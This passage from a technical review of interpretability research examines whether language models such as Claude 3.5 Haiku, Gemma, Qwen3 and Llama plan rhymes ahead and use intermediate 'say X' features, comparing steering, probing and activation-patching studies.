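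Some of the resulting lines lead naturally to the injected word. In a poem that begins with boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produces a second line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In other lines, the word fits less well, as when a poem about a bot named Claude, whose responses were never flawed, continues "who tried to be helpful and green". None of the published examples with an injected word keeps the original rhyme, so the injected plan seems to override the rhyme rather than compete with other words that satisfy it.

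One line listed as a successful "rabbit" injection ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% figure may include some lines that contain the right idea but not the exact word. The example also suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents something about the animal as well as the word's form, although a single line is weak evidence.

The injection result shows that changing the activations at the newline can control the ending of most of these poems, but not that Haiku would have formed a plan there without the injection. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They leave open whether the model didn't plan in the others or the CLT lacked a feature for the planned word.

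### Similar plans in newer Claude models

Anthropic researchers have since reported planned rhymes in two newer Claude models, using methods that don't depend on a CLT. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6. They had trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the newline activation mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible parts of the ending.

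This description alone is weak evidence of a plan. The copy that writes it is also a language model, so it could predict the rhyme from information about carrots and "grab it" even if the activation contained no plan. Descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

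To test the plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and subtracted the first from the second to get a difference, Δ. At the newline only, they then changed the residual stream h as follows:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The bars denote a vector's length, so α sets the size of the change relative to h. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. But fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because some were partly incoherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the steering's success rate at roughly 50%.

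They got a more consistent result when they returned to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the whole activation at the newline with one rebuilt from the edited description, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had localised the plan. The model then consistently wrote "mouse". This supports the original finding because it shows, without relying on the features the CLT found, that the activation at the newline controls the rhyme.

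The same replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may be inaccurate. The Opus result is evidence that the newline contains information about the rhyme, but not that the plan is as localised as it appears to be in Haiku.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses a "Jacobian lens", which averages over many texts to estimate which tokens an activation tends to make more likely at the current position or later. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one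 for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning, because it happened before the rhyme. But the researchers made the swap at all token positions, so the result doesn't show where the model stored the plan. Neither study isolates a planned-word feature like Haiku's "rabbit". *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many open models, and it describes the original Haiku work as qualitative.

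### Planned-word features and "say X" features

The "green" feature activates on the word "green" in a variety of ordinary texts, even when the word is misspelled. Lindsey and colleagues describe only "green" this way, but they call it equivalent to the "rabbit" planning feature, so "rabbit" probably behaves similarly. The "green" feature is a word feature if judged by what activates it in most text. Its role in planning appears only at the newline of a poem, where it is active even though the word hasn't appeared.

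Texas features similarly activate in the Dallas prompt, which never mentions Texas. In both cases, the model infers something and uses a feature that also responds when the text mentions it. But Texas is a step towards the answer "Austin", while "rabbit" is the word the model will eventually write.

A "say rabbit" feature does a different job. The two work together in the couplet, but they act at different positions:

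| | Planned-word feature "rabbit" | "Say rabbit" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is active in the couplet | The newline before the second line | The last position before "rabbit" |
| Next word at that position | "His" | "rabbit" |
| What activates it | Features for the rhyme | The planned-word feature, through attention |
| How it affects the ending | By activating "say rabbit" later in the text | By promoting "rabbit" as the next token |

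Injecting features helps distinguish a planned-word feature from one that makes the model say a word next. A strong "say green" feature at the newline should make the second line begin with "green". When Lindsey and colleagues injected the planned-word feature for "green" instead, the model wrote lines such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which lead up to the word and end with it.

The sweep over token positions also suggests that the planned-word feature has little useful direct effect on the logits and depends on later attention and other features. The description implies that the sweep included the last position before the rhyme. If so, adding the "green" feature there failed to make "green" the next word, even though a "say green" feature should have its clearest effect at that position.

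A list of promoted tokens could still be misleading. The researchers don't report the direct effects of their planned-word features, and "green" might appear at the top of such a list, as forms of "primary" did for the input feature in Gemma-2. Arad and colleagues' output score would probably be low, because it measures only changes in the next token. A label based on the usual activating text or on the next token would leave out what the feature does at the newline.

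### The depth of the plan

The text of the Haiku study does not give layer numbers for the planned-word features, and a feature's height in the study's graphs does not show its layer. Lindsey and colleagues position each feature by the length of the longest path connecting it to the token embeddings, whereas the companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues arranges features by layer. A feature with several steps below it therefore appears high in the Haiku graphs even if those steps took place in neighbouring layers.

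A feature can only activate features in higher layers, so the "rabbit" feature must be above the rhyme features that activate it and below the "say rabbit" features it activates. But this order doesn't show whether the "rabbit" feature is halfway up the model or much closer to the top.

The replacement experiment on Haiku gives a rough estimate of the plan's depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method uses activations from a "middle-to-late" layer, and in Haiku they used the layer where the plan had been localised. The plan is therefore probably available somewhere in that range, though the features that produced it could read from a lower layer. The experiment supports the claim that the plan forms below the top of the model, but it can't be used to identify the exact layer of the "rabbit" feature.

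In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the planned word "fight" appears at intermediate layers. *Verbalizable Representations* also finds that readouts in the last few layers generally switch to the next token. One would expect this at the start of a line, where the model has to write a first word before the rhyme.

Along the path from "it" to "rabbit", the Haiku features follow the usual order. Features tied to the first line come first, followed by features for rhymes, candidate words and finally "say rabbit". The "rabbit" feature is unusual because it represents a specific word at a point where features are typically more abstract. But it also represents a plan, and Lindsey and colleagues count plans as high-level concepts, along with sentiments and reasoning steps.

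Whether the "rabbit" feature is an exception depends on the definition of an output feature. It is an exception if an output feature only has to cause the model to write a word, even several tokens later. If an output feature has to promote its word as the next token, "rabbit" is better described as a word feature that the model uses as a plan, and "say rabbit" is the output feature. Under that narrower definition, the couplet shows a long delay between a feature and its effect on the text, but not an output feature at an unexpected depth.

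## Rhyme planning in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the "rabbit" experiments on it. Five studies have looked for similar planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to no planning on the original carrot couplet. They mostly agree that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme, but differ on whether the newline also affects it and whether the model writes the rest of the second line to suit its ending.

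### Tests for forward and backward planning

To test for forward planning, researchers change the model's activations before it writes the second line and check whether the rhyme changes as intended. How much this proves depends on where they make the change. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line still has to use the last word of the first. If researchers change the activations at that word from "brick" to "rain", the model will rhyme with "rain" without having planned anything. An effect at the newline is stronger evidence because a newline has no sound, so the model must have put any rhyme information there. But the newline may hold only a copy of the first line's rhyme sound, which the model looks up later.

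Backward planning needs a separate test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this representation might later cause it to write "Austin". But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so representing "Austin" early and later writing it would not by itself be backward planning.

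*What's the Plan?* counts backward planning as successful only if the words leading up to the planned ending make that ending more likely. A change in those words is not enough, since almost any disturbance can change them.

### Steering at the end of the first line

*What's the Plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as words in "-ight", and collected 105 first lines for each group, written by Claude models. To steer from rhyme A to rhyme B, they used 85 lines from each group to compute a vector:

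v = 1.5 × (mean activation for lines ending in B − mean activation for lines ending in A)

They added v to the residual stream at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept whichever layer and position worked best. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers. The steered models produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

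These vectors seem to represent a sound more than a particular word. In a smaller experiment, the researchers steered at the newline to try to make the line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. They could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The experiment used one test line and vectors computed from a handful of prompts, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests a difference from Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues could suppress "rabbit" and make the line end in "habit" instead.

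Hanna and Ameisen steered with features instead of average activations. They studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a transcoder for each layer. At the end of a couplet's first line, they found features for parts of a rhyme. One feature might respond to the vowel in "-ayed" and another to its final consonant. They multiplied these features' activations by −3, then added the rhyme features from a different couplet at seven times their original strength.

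The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. If words that share only a vowel count as rhymes, accuracy rises to as much as 60% with steering and 80% without. The automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so the 40% figure may understate how much the rhyme depends on this position.

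Both experiments show that later output depends on rhyme information at the end of the first line, which both groups call forward planning. But a model that picked the rhyme only when it was due, by attending back to the last word of the first line, would give much the same result. Evidence from the newline and the words between it and the rhyme is therefore more useful for telling whether the model plans.

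### A rhyme feature that is active on the newline

*What's the Plan?* also includes a closer counterpart to Haiku's planned-word features. In a public SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about halfway up the model, feature 5862 activates on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to activate on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but it does not activate on the newline after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to plan. This pattern appeared in a sample of 100 couplets.

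The feature activates on the first newline but not the second, although both lines end in an "-ight" word. This suggests that the model keeps the sound where it will use it again, since a feature that simply stayed active after any "-ight" word should activate on both newlines.

To test the effect of feature 5862, the researchers subtracted the decoder vector of feature 14069, which activates on words that rhyme with "deep", from that of feature 5862 and steered with the result at the newline. The first line was "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", and the model normally ended the next line in "keep" or "keeps". With steering, 832 of 1,000 completions had the new rhyme, in endings such as "darkest night". This is strong evidence that the direction can control the rhyme, at least for this line. The test doesn't isolate the effect of feature 5862, because it also subtracted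 the "deep" feature. It also doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction at normal strength, because steering forced it to a high value.

Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, number 63080 in layer 25, which also activates on words that rhyme with "night". But on the following newline, it is no more active than on words with a different rhyme. This is consistent with the finding that steering at the newline doesn't work in Llama. Labeling the two features by the words that activate them most would probably give them the same label, but only the Gemma feature seems to have a role at the newline.

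### Decodable and causal sites

A model can hold information at the newline without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) test for the presence and use of this information separately in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first test where a simple classifier can decode the coming rhyme word, then where changing the activations changes the rhyme.

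For decoding, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. Each probe takes the residual stream at one layer and position and predicts the word the model will write at the end of the second line. Probes at the last word and at the newline did much better than probes at later positions. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

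The newline's advantage also grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the first word of the second line rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

However, a probe can succeed even when the model has no plan. If attention has copied the sound of "fright" to the newline, a probe can learn that "night" often follows, even if the model has not chosen any word and never uses the copy. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the matching activation from another. Their pairs of prompts differ only in the last word of the first line, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". A patch succeeds if the model, given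 "fright", writes a rhyme for "fear". Because the paired words are close in meaning, a change of topic is unlikely to explain a success.

Patching every layer at once gave these success rates in some of the larger models:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

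Only Gemma-3-27B had a substantial effect at the newline, and none of the other 13 models had an effect above 7%. The test used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much. Ma and Rui found the same contrast when they switched to steering vectors with a larger set of lines.

Patching one layer at a time reveals a "handoff" from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but patching the newline does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word drops sharply and the effect at the newline rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such crossover, and the last word remains the effective site.

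Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui ranked heads by their attention from the newline to the last word, then changed only what the top heads copied from that word. When they patched five heads, the patched rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. Patching only one, two or three of the top heads had almost no effect, and the same was true of patching random heads or MLP outputs at the newline.

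The near-zero results elsewhere show that changing the newline has little effect while the last word remains intact. The newline could still be a backup that matters only when the last word is unavailable. *What's the Plan?* tested for this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to each token. The model still rhymed well when either the last word or the newline was blocked, but not when both were. A similar test on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would show whether their decodable newline signal works as a backup.

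### Writing the line to fit its ending

The evidence on backward planning is harder to reconcile. The main test in *What's the Plan?* takes two lines of a poem, the second written by the model, and removes the first line and the last word of the second. The model then completes the remaining fragment with no sign that it came from a poem. If the model wrote the line to lead up to a rhyme for "brick", it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another rhyming word more often than chance.

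All the models passed this test. The chance level was the average rate of rhymes from groups other than the original line's target. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, steering towards "-ight" changed the line from the third word on, turning "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

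However, the test doesn't show how early the planning starts. If a model writes most of a line freely and only then sets up the phrase "in the night", the fragment will still favour "night". Topic may also help. "-ight" words such as "night", "light" and "bright" often appear together, so a vector computed from lines with these words could carry some meaning as well as a sound.

For a more direct comparison, Hanna and Ameisen took the second line the model wrote normally and the one it wrote under steering, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model complete both fragments with the steering still on. If the steered fragment led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original fragment, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

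They also had the models complete the steered fragment with the steering off. Across models, the original rhyme returned almost 60% of the time, so the new wording had not committed the model to the new ending. The original fragment led to the original rhyme almost every time, but this is not clear evidence of backward planning because the experiment included only lines that had already rhymed successfully.

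*What's the Plan?* and this experiment both cover Qwen3 models, so the choice of model does not explain their different results, but the tests measure different things. Removing the first line leaves the model with only the fragment to use, so even a slight preference for the rhyme can show up. When present, the first line and the steering already give the model a strong cue for the rhyme, so a small contribution from the wording is harder to detect. The two results are compatible if Qwen3 models adapt only the last few words of a line to its ending, rather than the whole line.

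Attribution graphs for the larger Qwen-3 models support this reading. In one couplet, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry activate about halfway through the second line. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward its rhyme features. The model begins the second line with little planning and retrieves the rhyme as it nears the end.

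Gemma 2 9B shows a similar pattern. *What's the Plan?* steers the model at the newline and identifies two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that carry the rhyme to later positions. In four couplets, setting only these heads to their steered activations reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the steered wording. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at some positions, usually towards the end of the second line.

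### Local planning with "say X" features

Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that seem to plan a short phrase. In some couplets where Qwen-3 14B writes "in the night", a "say night" feature is already active when the next word is "in" or "the". This feature is more specific than a rhyme feature.

The researchers tested such features outside poetry by steering with them on 100 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They checked whether the output was coherent and contained the intended word, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to fit. Steering often produced the word. When the output was also coherent, the models, especially the larger ones, sometimes wrote whole phrases, such as "had a recurring dream", instead of inserting the word abruptly.

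Only a few outputs met all three conditions, and the result was sensitive to steering strength. The features appeared in a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen regard them as part of a planning mechanism that is beginning to emerge as models get larger. They found clearer planning when the same models had to choose between "a" and "an", where the planned noun comes just one token later.

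### Effects at the last token before the rhyme

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Like Lindsey and colleagues, he used cross-layer transcoders. He suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, trying this intervention at every token position.

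In one prompt, the model has to complete "And found a hidden passage" with a rhyme for "about". Injecting an "around" feature at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to 0.457. Injecting it at any earlier position left the probability near 5 × 10⁻⁸. Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly sharp peak in Haiku, but it was at the newline, several words before the rhyme, whereas Jacopin's was immediately before the rhyme word.

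The first version of the paper called this position the planning site. In the second version, from July 2026, Jacopin renames it the "commitment site" and states that the newline is causally inert in these models. He now claims to replicate only the existence of a single effective position. For the correction, he cites later experiments at the newline that he plans to report separately. Consistent with this, Ma and Rui found almost no newline effect in small Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models.

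A peak at the last token is weak evidence of planning. To find features to inject, Jacopin searched for decoder vectors that point towards the embedding of a particular English word. Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, so a feature chosen this way should directly promote its word as the next token, as a "say around" feature does, without any planning.

The strongest injections with Jacopin's largest dictionary used features for "black" and "kind" in layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. A feature in that layer can affect only the next token, so the architecture guarantees the result for these features.

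The average results are also much weaker than the best examples. With the smaller Gemma dictionary, the injected word had its highest probability at the last token in 95 of 136 cases, or 70%. But that highest probability was below one in a million in 98 of the cases and reached 10% in only nine. The 70% success rate for Haiku is the share of injections after which the intended word appeared in the line, so the two figures are not comparable.

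Jacopin had first tried six other methods, including contrastive steering vectors and activation patching. None suppressed the features for the natural rhyme or produced the target word. The first version of his paper concluded that CLTs are necessary for observing planning. The second limits this claim to the six methods he tested, since *What's the Plan?* reports success with simple steering vectors. Jacopin intervened just before the rhyme and required one particular word to become the most likely, whereas *What's the Plan?* intervened at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right rhyme.

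This is a single-author study of two small models, and several of its tests use few prompts. Its most useful finding about planning is that neither model seems to have a counterpart to Haiku's plan at the newline.

### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in terms of individual SAE features. A feature counts as a planning feature for a later token if it meets two criteria:

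- The later token appears near the top of the feature's output list.
- Subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next one and the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output.

The paper calls it improvisation when a feature has the token on its list but affects that token only immediately before the model writes it. The paper excludes cases where the token already appears in the prompt or where steering produces nonsense.

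Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria at any step. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last token. Other features responded to sounds such as "/et/" or to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". They suggest that the model improvised by combining these cues at the end of the line, as Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected Haiku to do.

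The criteria test for a particular word, so they could miss a plan for a sound. A feature for words like "habit" and "rabbit" might shape the line without having "habit" on its output list. Even Gemma 2 9B seems to represent a rhyme mostly as a sound, so the result is better evidence against a plan for "habit" than against all planning in this couplet.

In Python programming, the same model sometimes did meet the criteria. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 problems it had solved and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. In one problem, the model has to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Before it writes the first line of code, a layer-17 feature promotes "sort", and the model then writes code to sort the digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

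Some of the other examples are less convincing. For a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the method traces a plan for the "2" in the formula to a layer-0 feature on the word "find", around the eighteenth token of the prompt. If "find" belongs to an instruction such as "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet processed the words that identify the formula. The feature may affect the code for a reason other than planning.

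This method is prone to chance matches because it compares the output lists of tens of thousands of active features with every token the model later writes, and common tokens such as "1" and "2" will sometimes match by accident. The steering test removes many of these matches, but a strong intervention can change the code without removing a plan. The researchers found features that passed both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens seemed relevant.

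### Why the studies disagree

The table summarises each study's results. "Forward" refers to whether an intervention before the second line changed that line's ending, and "backward" refers to whether the intervening words led up to that ending.

| Study | Models | Tool | Effective site | Depth | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the Plan?* | 23 models, 1B–32B | Average-difference steering | Last word in all; newline mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Lower layers at the last word, middle layers at the newline | Yes, in all | Yes, in all, but weaker in small models |
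| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and activation patching | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Handoff near layer 30 of 62 | At the newline in one model | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Transcoder features | End of the first line | No layers in the main account | Yes, at 8B and 14B | Little, apart from short phrases |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | CLT features | Last prompt token; newline inert | Strongest effects from features near the top | No effect at the newline | Not shown |
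| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | SAE features | Last token in the couplet; earlier tokens in some code | Layers 0 and 17 in code examples | Not in the couplet; in 13 code problems | Not in the couplet; in the same 13 problems |

Larger models rhyme better, respond more strongly to steering in most of the experiments, and have more decodable rhyme information at the newline. But size alone doesn't determine whether the newline controls the rhyme, because it does so in Gemma 2 9B and not in the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Something about the models' architecture or training must also matter, but none of the studies identifies it.

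The sharpest disagreement is over the definition of planning. All the evidence indicates that Qwen3-32B uses the last word of the first line to choose its rhyme. *What's the Plan?* counts this dependence as forward planning. Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word, and count only an effect at the newline as a sign of a new planning site. Their description seems more accurate if the only evidence is an intervention at the last word, since that intervention would have the same effect on a model that improvised its rhyme.

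The prompts also matter because they leave the models different amounts of text to plan. In *What's the Plan?*, the model writes the entire second line. Ma and Rui supply its opening words, such as "and hoped that", so they can test the rhyme but not whether planning affects those words. In the example above, Jacopin supplies everything except the last word. He also adds an earlier couplet, because Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when he gave it a single line. Results from a model that needs this much help to rhyme may not show how it would compose a line freely.

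Dictionary coverage can explain some missing features. In Jacopin's smaller Gemma dictionary, only 98 words in 35 rhyme groups had features clear enough to use. The circuits that Nainani and colleagues examined had to reproduce only 60% of the model's prediction, so they could have left out a planning feature. But coverage can't explain why the newline is inert in most models. Activation patching at the newline also has almost no effect, even though it replaces the entire residual stream, including anything a dictionary would miss.

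The most likely explanation is that open models keep the rhyme in different places and that researchers apply different standards for calling it a plan. Haiku, like Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, uses the newline. The evidence that Haiku plans a specific word and writes the line to suit it is stronger than any evidence in the open-model studies.

### Depth and position

Most of these results concern position in the text rather than depth in the model. Jacopin's correction moves the effective site by nearly a whole line but leaves every feature in the same layer. His strongest features are near the top of Gemma 2 2B and promote their words as the next token, so they fit the usual depth gradient well.

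Jacopin hypothesizes that a model can search for rhymes within about 16 layers but needs more layers to commit to one. When he read intermediate predictions from the residual stream, rhyme words persisted from layer 14 to the output in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but faded before the output in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and he tested skipping groups of layers on only ten couplets. In the second version, he presents the idea as something for others to test.

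The best evidence on depth comes from the two Gemma models that use the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme to the newline, and patching there has its largest effect at layer 33 of 62. Information that controls a word several tokens later is therefore present about halfway through the model's layers. In Gemma 2 9B, steering works at layer 27 of 42. The heads in layers 30 and 31 then move the rhyme to later positions, where MLPs in layers 30 to 39 convert it into predictions of particular words.

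This sequence also follows the depth gradient, since the middle layers represent a sound and the upper layers convert it into words. The "-ight" feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is unusual because it has a recognisable trigger and a clear delayed effect at a depth where many features have neither. It is not an output feature in the narrow sense, because it doesn't promote an "-ight" word as the next token when it is active on the newline.

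The local "say night" features in Qwen-3 14B come closer to that description, because they promote a particular word before it is due. They may be exceptions to the depth gradient, depending on which layers they are in, but the main account of the couplets gives only their positions in the text.

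## “Say X” features that act as intermediate steps

In the rhyme experiments, features for a word influenced text that the model wrote several tokens later. Features that promote a word can also influence one another while the model chooses a single token. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt, "say a capital" features help activate "say Austin" features.

Each feature in such a chain must be in a higher layer than the one before, so "say a capital" cannot be in the last layer. But a chain of two features could still be in the top two layers, where output features are expected. Whether these features are exceptions depends on which layers they are in and on whether promoting a token is their main role or a side effect.

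### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku reaches "Austin" through two branches, one from "Dallas" to Texas and one from "capital" to "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues tested these branches by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

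They also replaced the Texas features with features for other places, and the California features produced "Sacramento". Features that did not represent a US state needed stronger injections, and the researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit active on this prompt.

The answer "Austin" is poor evidence for the Texas step on its own, because a model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Haiku seems to have such a link, since Lindsey and colleagues report that it uses "shortcut" reasoning alongside the two-step route. The swap is better evidence because a shortcut from Dallas to Austin cannot produce "Sacramento".

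The experiments don't rule out a simpler account of how the two branches combine. Suppose Texas features directly add 2 to the logit of every Texan city, and "say a capital" does the same for every state capital. Austin gains 4, while Houston and Sacramento gain 2 each, so the model answers "Austin" without a "say Austin" feature. "Say a capital" would then be an ordinary output feature rather than an intermediate step.

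In Haiku's graph, "say a capital" acts at least partly through "say Austin", and inhibiting either branch weakens "say Austin". This doesn't show how much of the answer depends on that route. One could measure this by inhibiting "say a capital" while holding "say Austin" at its normal activation and checking how much the logit of "Austin" still falls. Hanna and Ameisen later ran a test of this kind on a different task.

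### The same circuit in Gemma-2-2B

The text of the Haiku study gives no layer numbers for these features either. In a review of attempts to replicate that work, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The model activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and it also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

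In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the Texas step in Gemma by swapping Texas features for California ones. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set California features to ten times their original values. On a version of the prompt that ends "has its capital in", the most likely next token changed from "Austin" (probability 0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303), and the probability of "Austin" fell to 0.087.

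The second most likely token after the swap was "San", with probability 0.112, presumably the start of a name such as San Francisco. This suggests that the California features promote Californian names in general, as well as helping select the capital. If so, the additive account is partly right, because a state feature has some effect on the logits apart from its role as an intermediate step.

The intervention covered layers 16 to 21, and the model ran normally above them. Any new computation that turned California into "Sacramento" therefore happened in the top four layers. A "say Sacramento" or "say Austin" feature at that depth would fit the usual input-to-output pattern.

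"Say a capital" may form much earlier. The paper links to a public graph of the Dallas prompt, in which the researchers grouped these features by hand:

| Feature group | Token where the features are active | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital" | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| "State" | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| "Capital cities / say a capital city" | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

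The swap experiment used a CLT, but Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, the website that hosts the graph, lists the graph's dictionary as a set of per-layer transcoders, so each feature writes only to its own layer. The two branches overlap in depth, with some of the "say a capital city" features in lower layers than some of the Texas features. This is possible because neither group needs the other's output.

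Three of the four "say a capital city" features are between about 65% and 85% of the way up the model, so they are only mildly surprising as output features. The fourth, in layer 7, is about 30% of the way up and would be a clear exception. But it is unclear from the group's label whether its features represent capital cities or make the model name one. Gemma-2's tied embeddings also make it easier for a feature that represents capital cities to appear to promote their names. Without an intervention on the layer-7 feature alone, that feature is weak evidence of an output feature at that depth.

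The Texas step, at least, doesn't seem to be an artifact of trained dictionaries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the individual MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the output and kept the highest-scoring ones. Small sets of these neurons carried out steps such as mapping a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. This is more direct evidence for the Texas step than for a separate "say a capital" step.

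### Using 9 without answering 9

An intermediate result can also be a plausible but wrong answer. The Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" checks whether two values are equal, and Haiku correctly completes it with "27". Haiku needs the sum of 4 and 5 as an intermediate step, but "9" would be the wrong next token.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "4 + 5" have two effects with opposite signs. By default, they push the model towards saying "9". When other features indicate that there is more to calculate, they also activate later features that use 9 as a step towards 27. A group of "expression type" features, which represent the kind of calculation, helps determine which circuit the model uses.

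On this account, the model only has to make another answer more likely than "9", and can leave the direct push towards "9" in place. Suppose the "4 + 5" features directly add 2 to the logit of "9", while the later features they help to activate add 6 to the logit of "27". If the two logits were otherwise equal, "27" would be about 55 times as likely as "9". If the later features also subtracted 3 from the logit of "9", the ratio would rise to about 1,100, with the direct contribution from the "4 + 5" features unchanged.

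The evidence for this account comes from the attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive of a general strategy. A direct test would suppress the expression-type features and check whether the model answers "9" more often. Another addition problem provides better causal evidence, since suppressing a related feature there had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the answer through later features.

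### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied a case where the candidate word is correct but another word must come before it. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant", so the choice of article depends on the next word, as in Claude's "An astronomer". A related task begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model needs the answer, 1, to choose "is" rather than "are".

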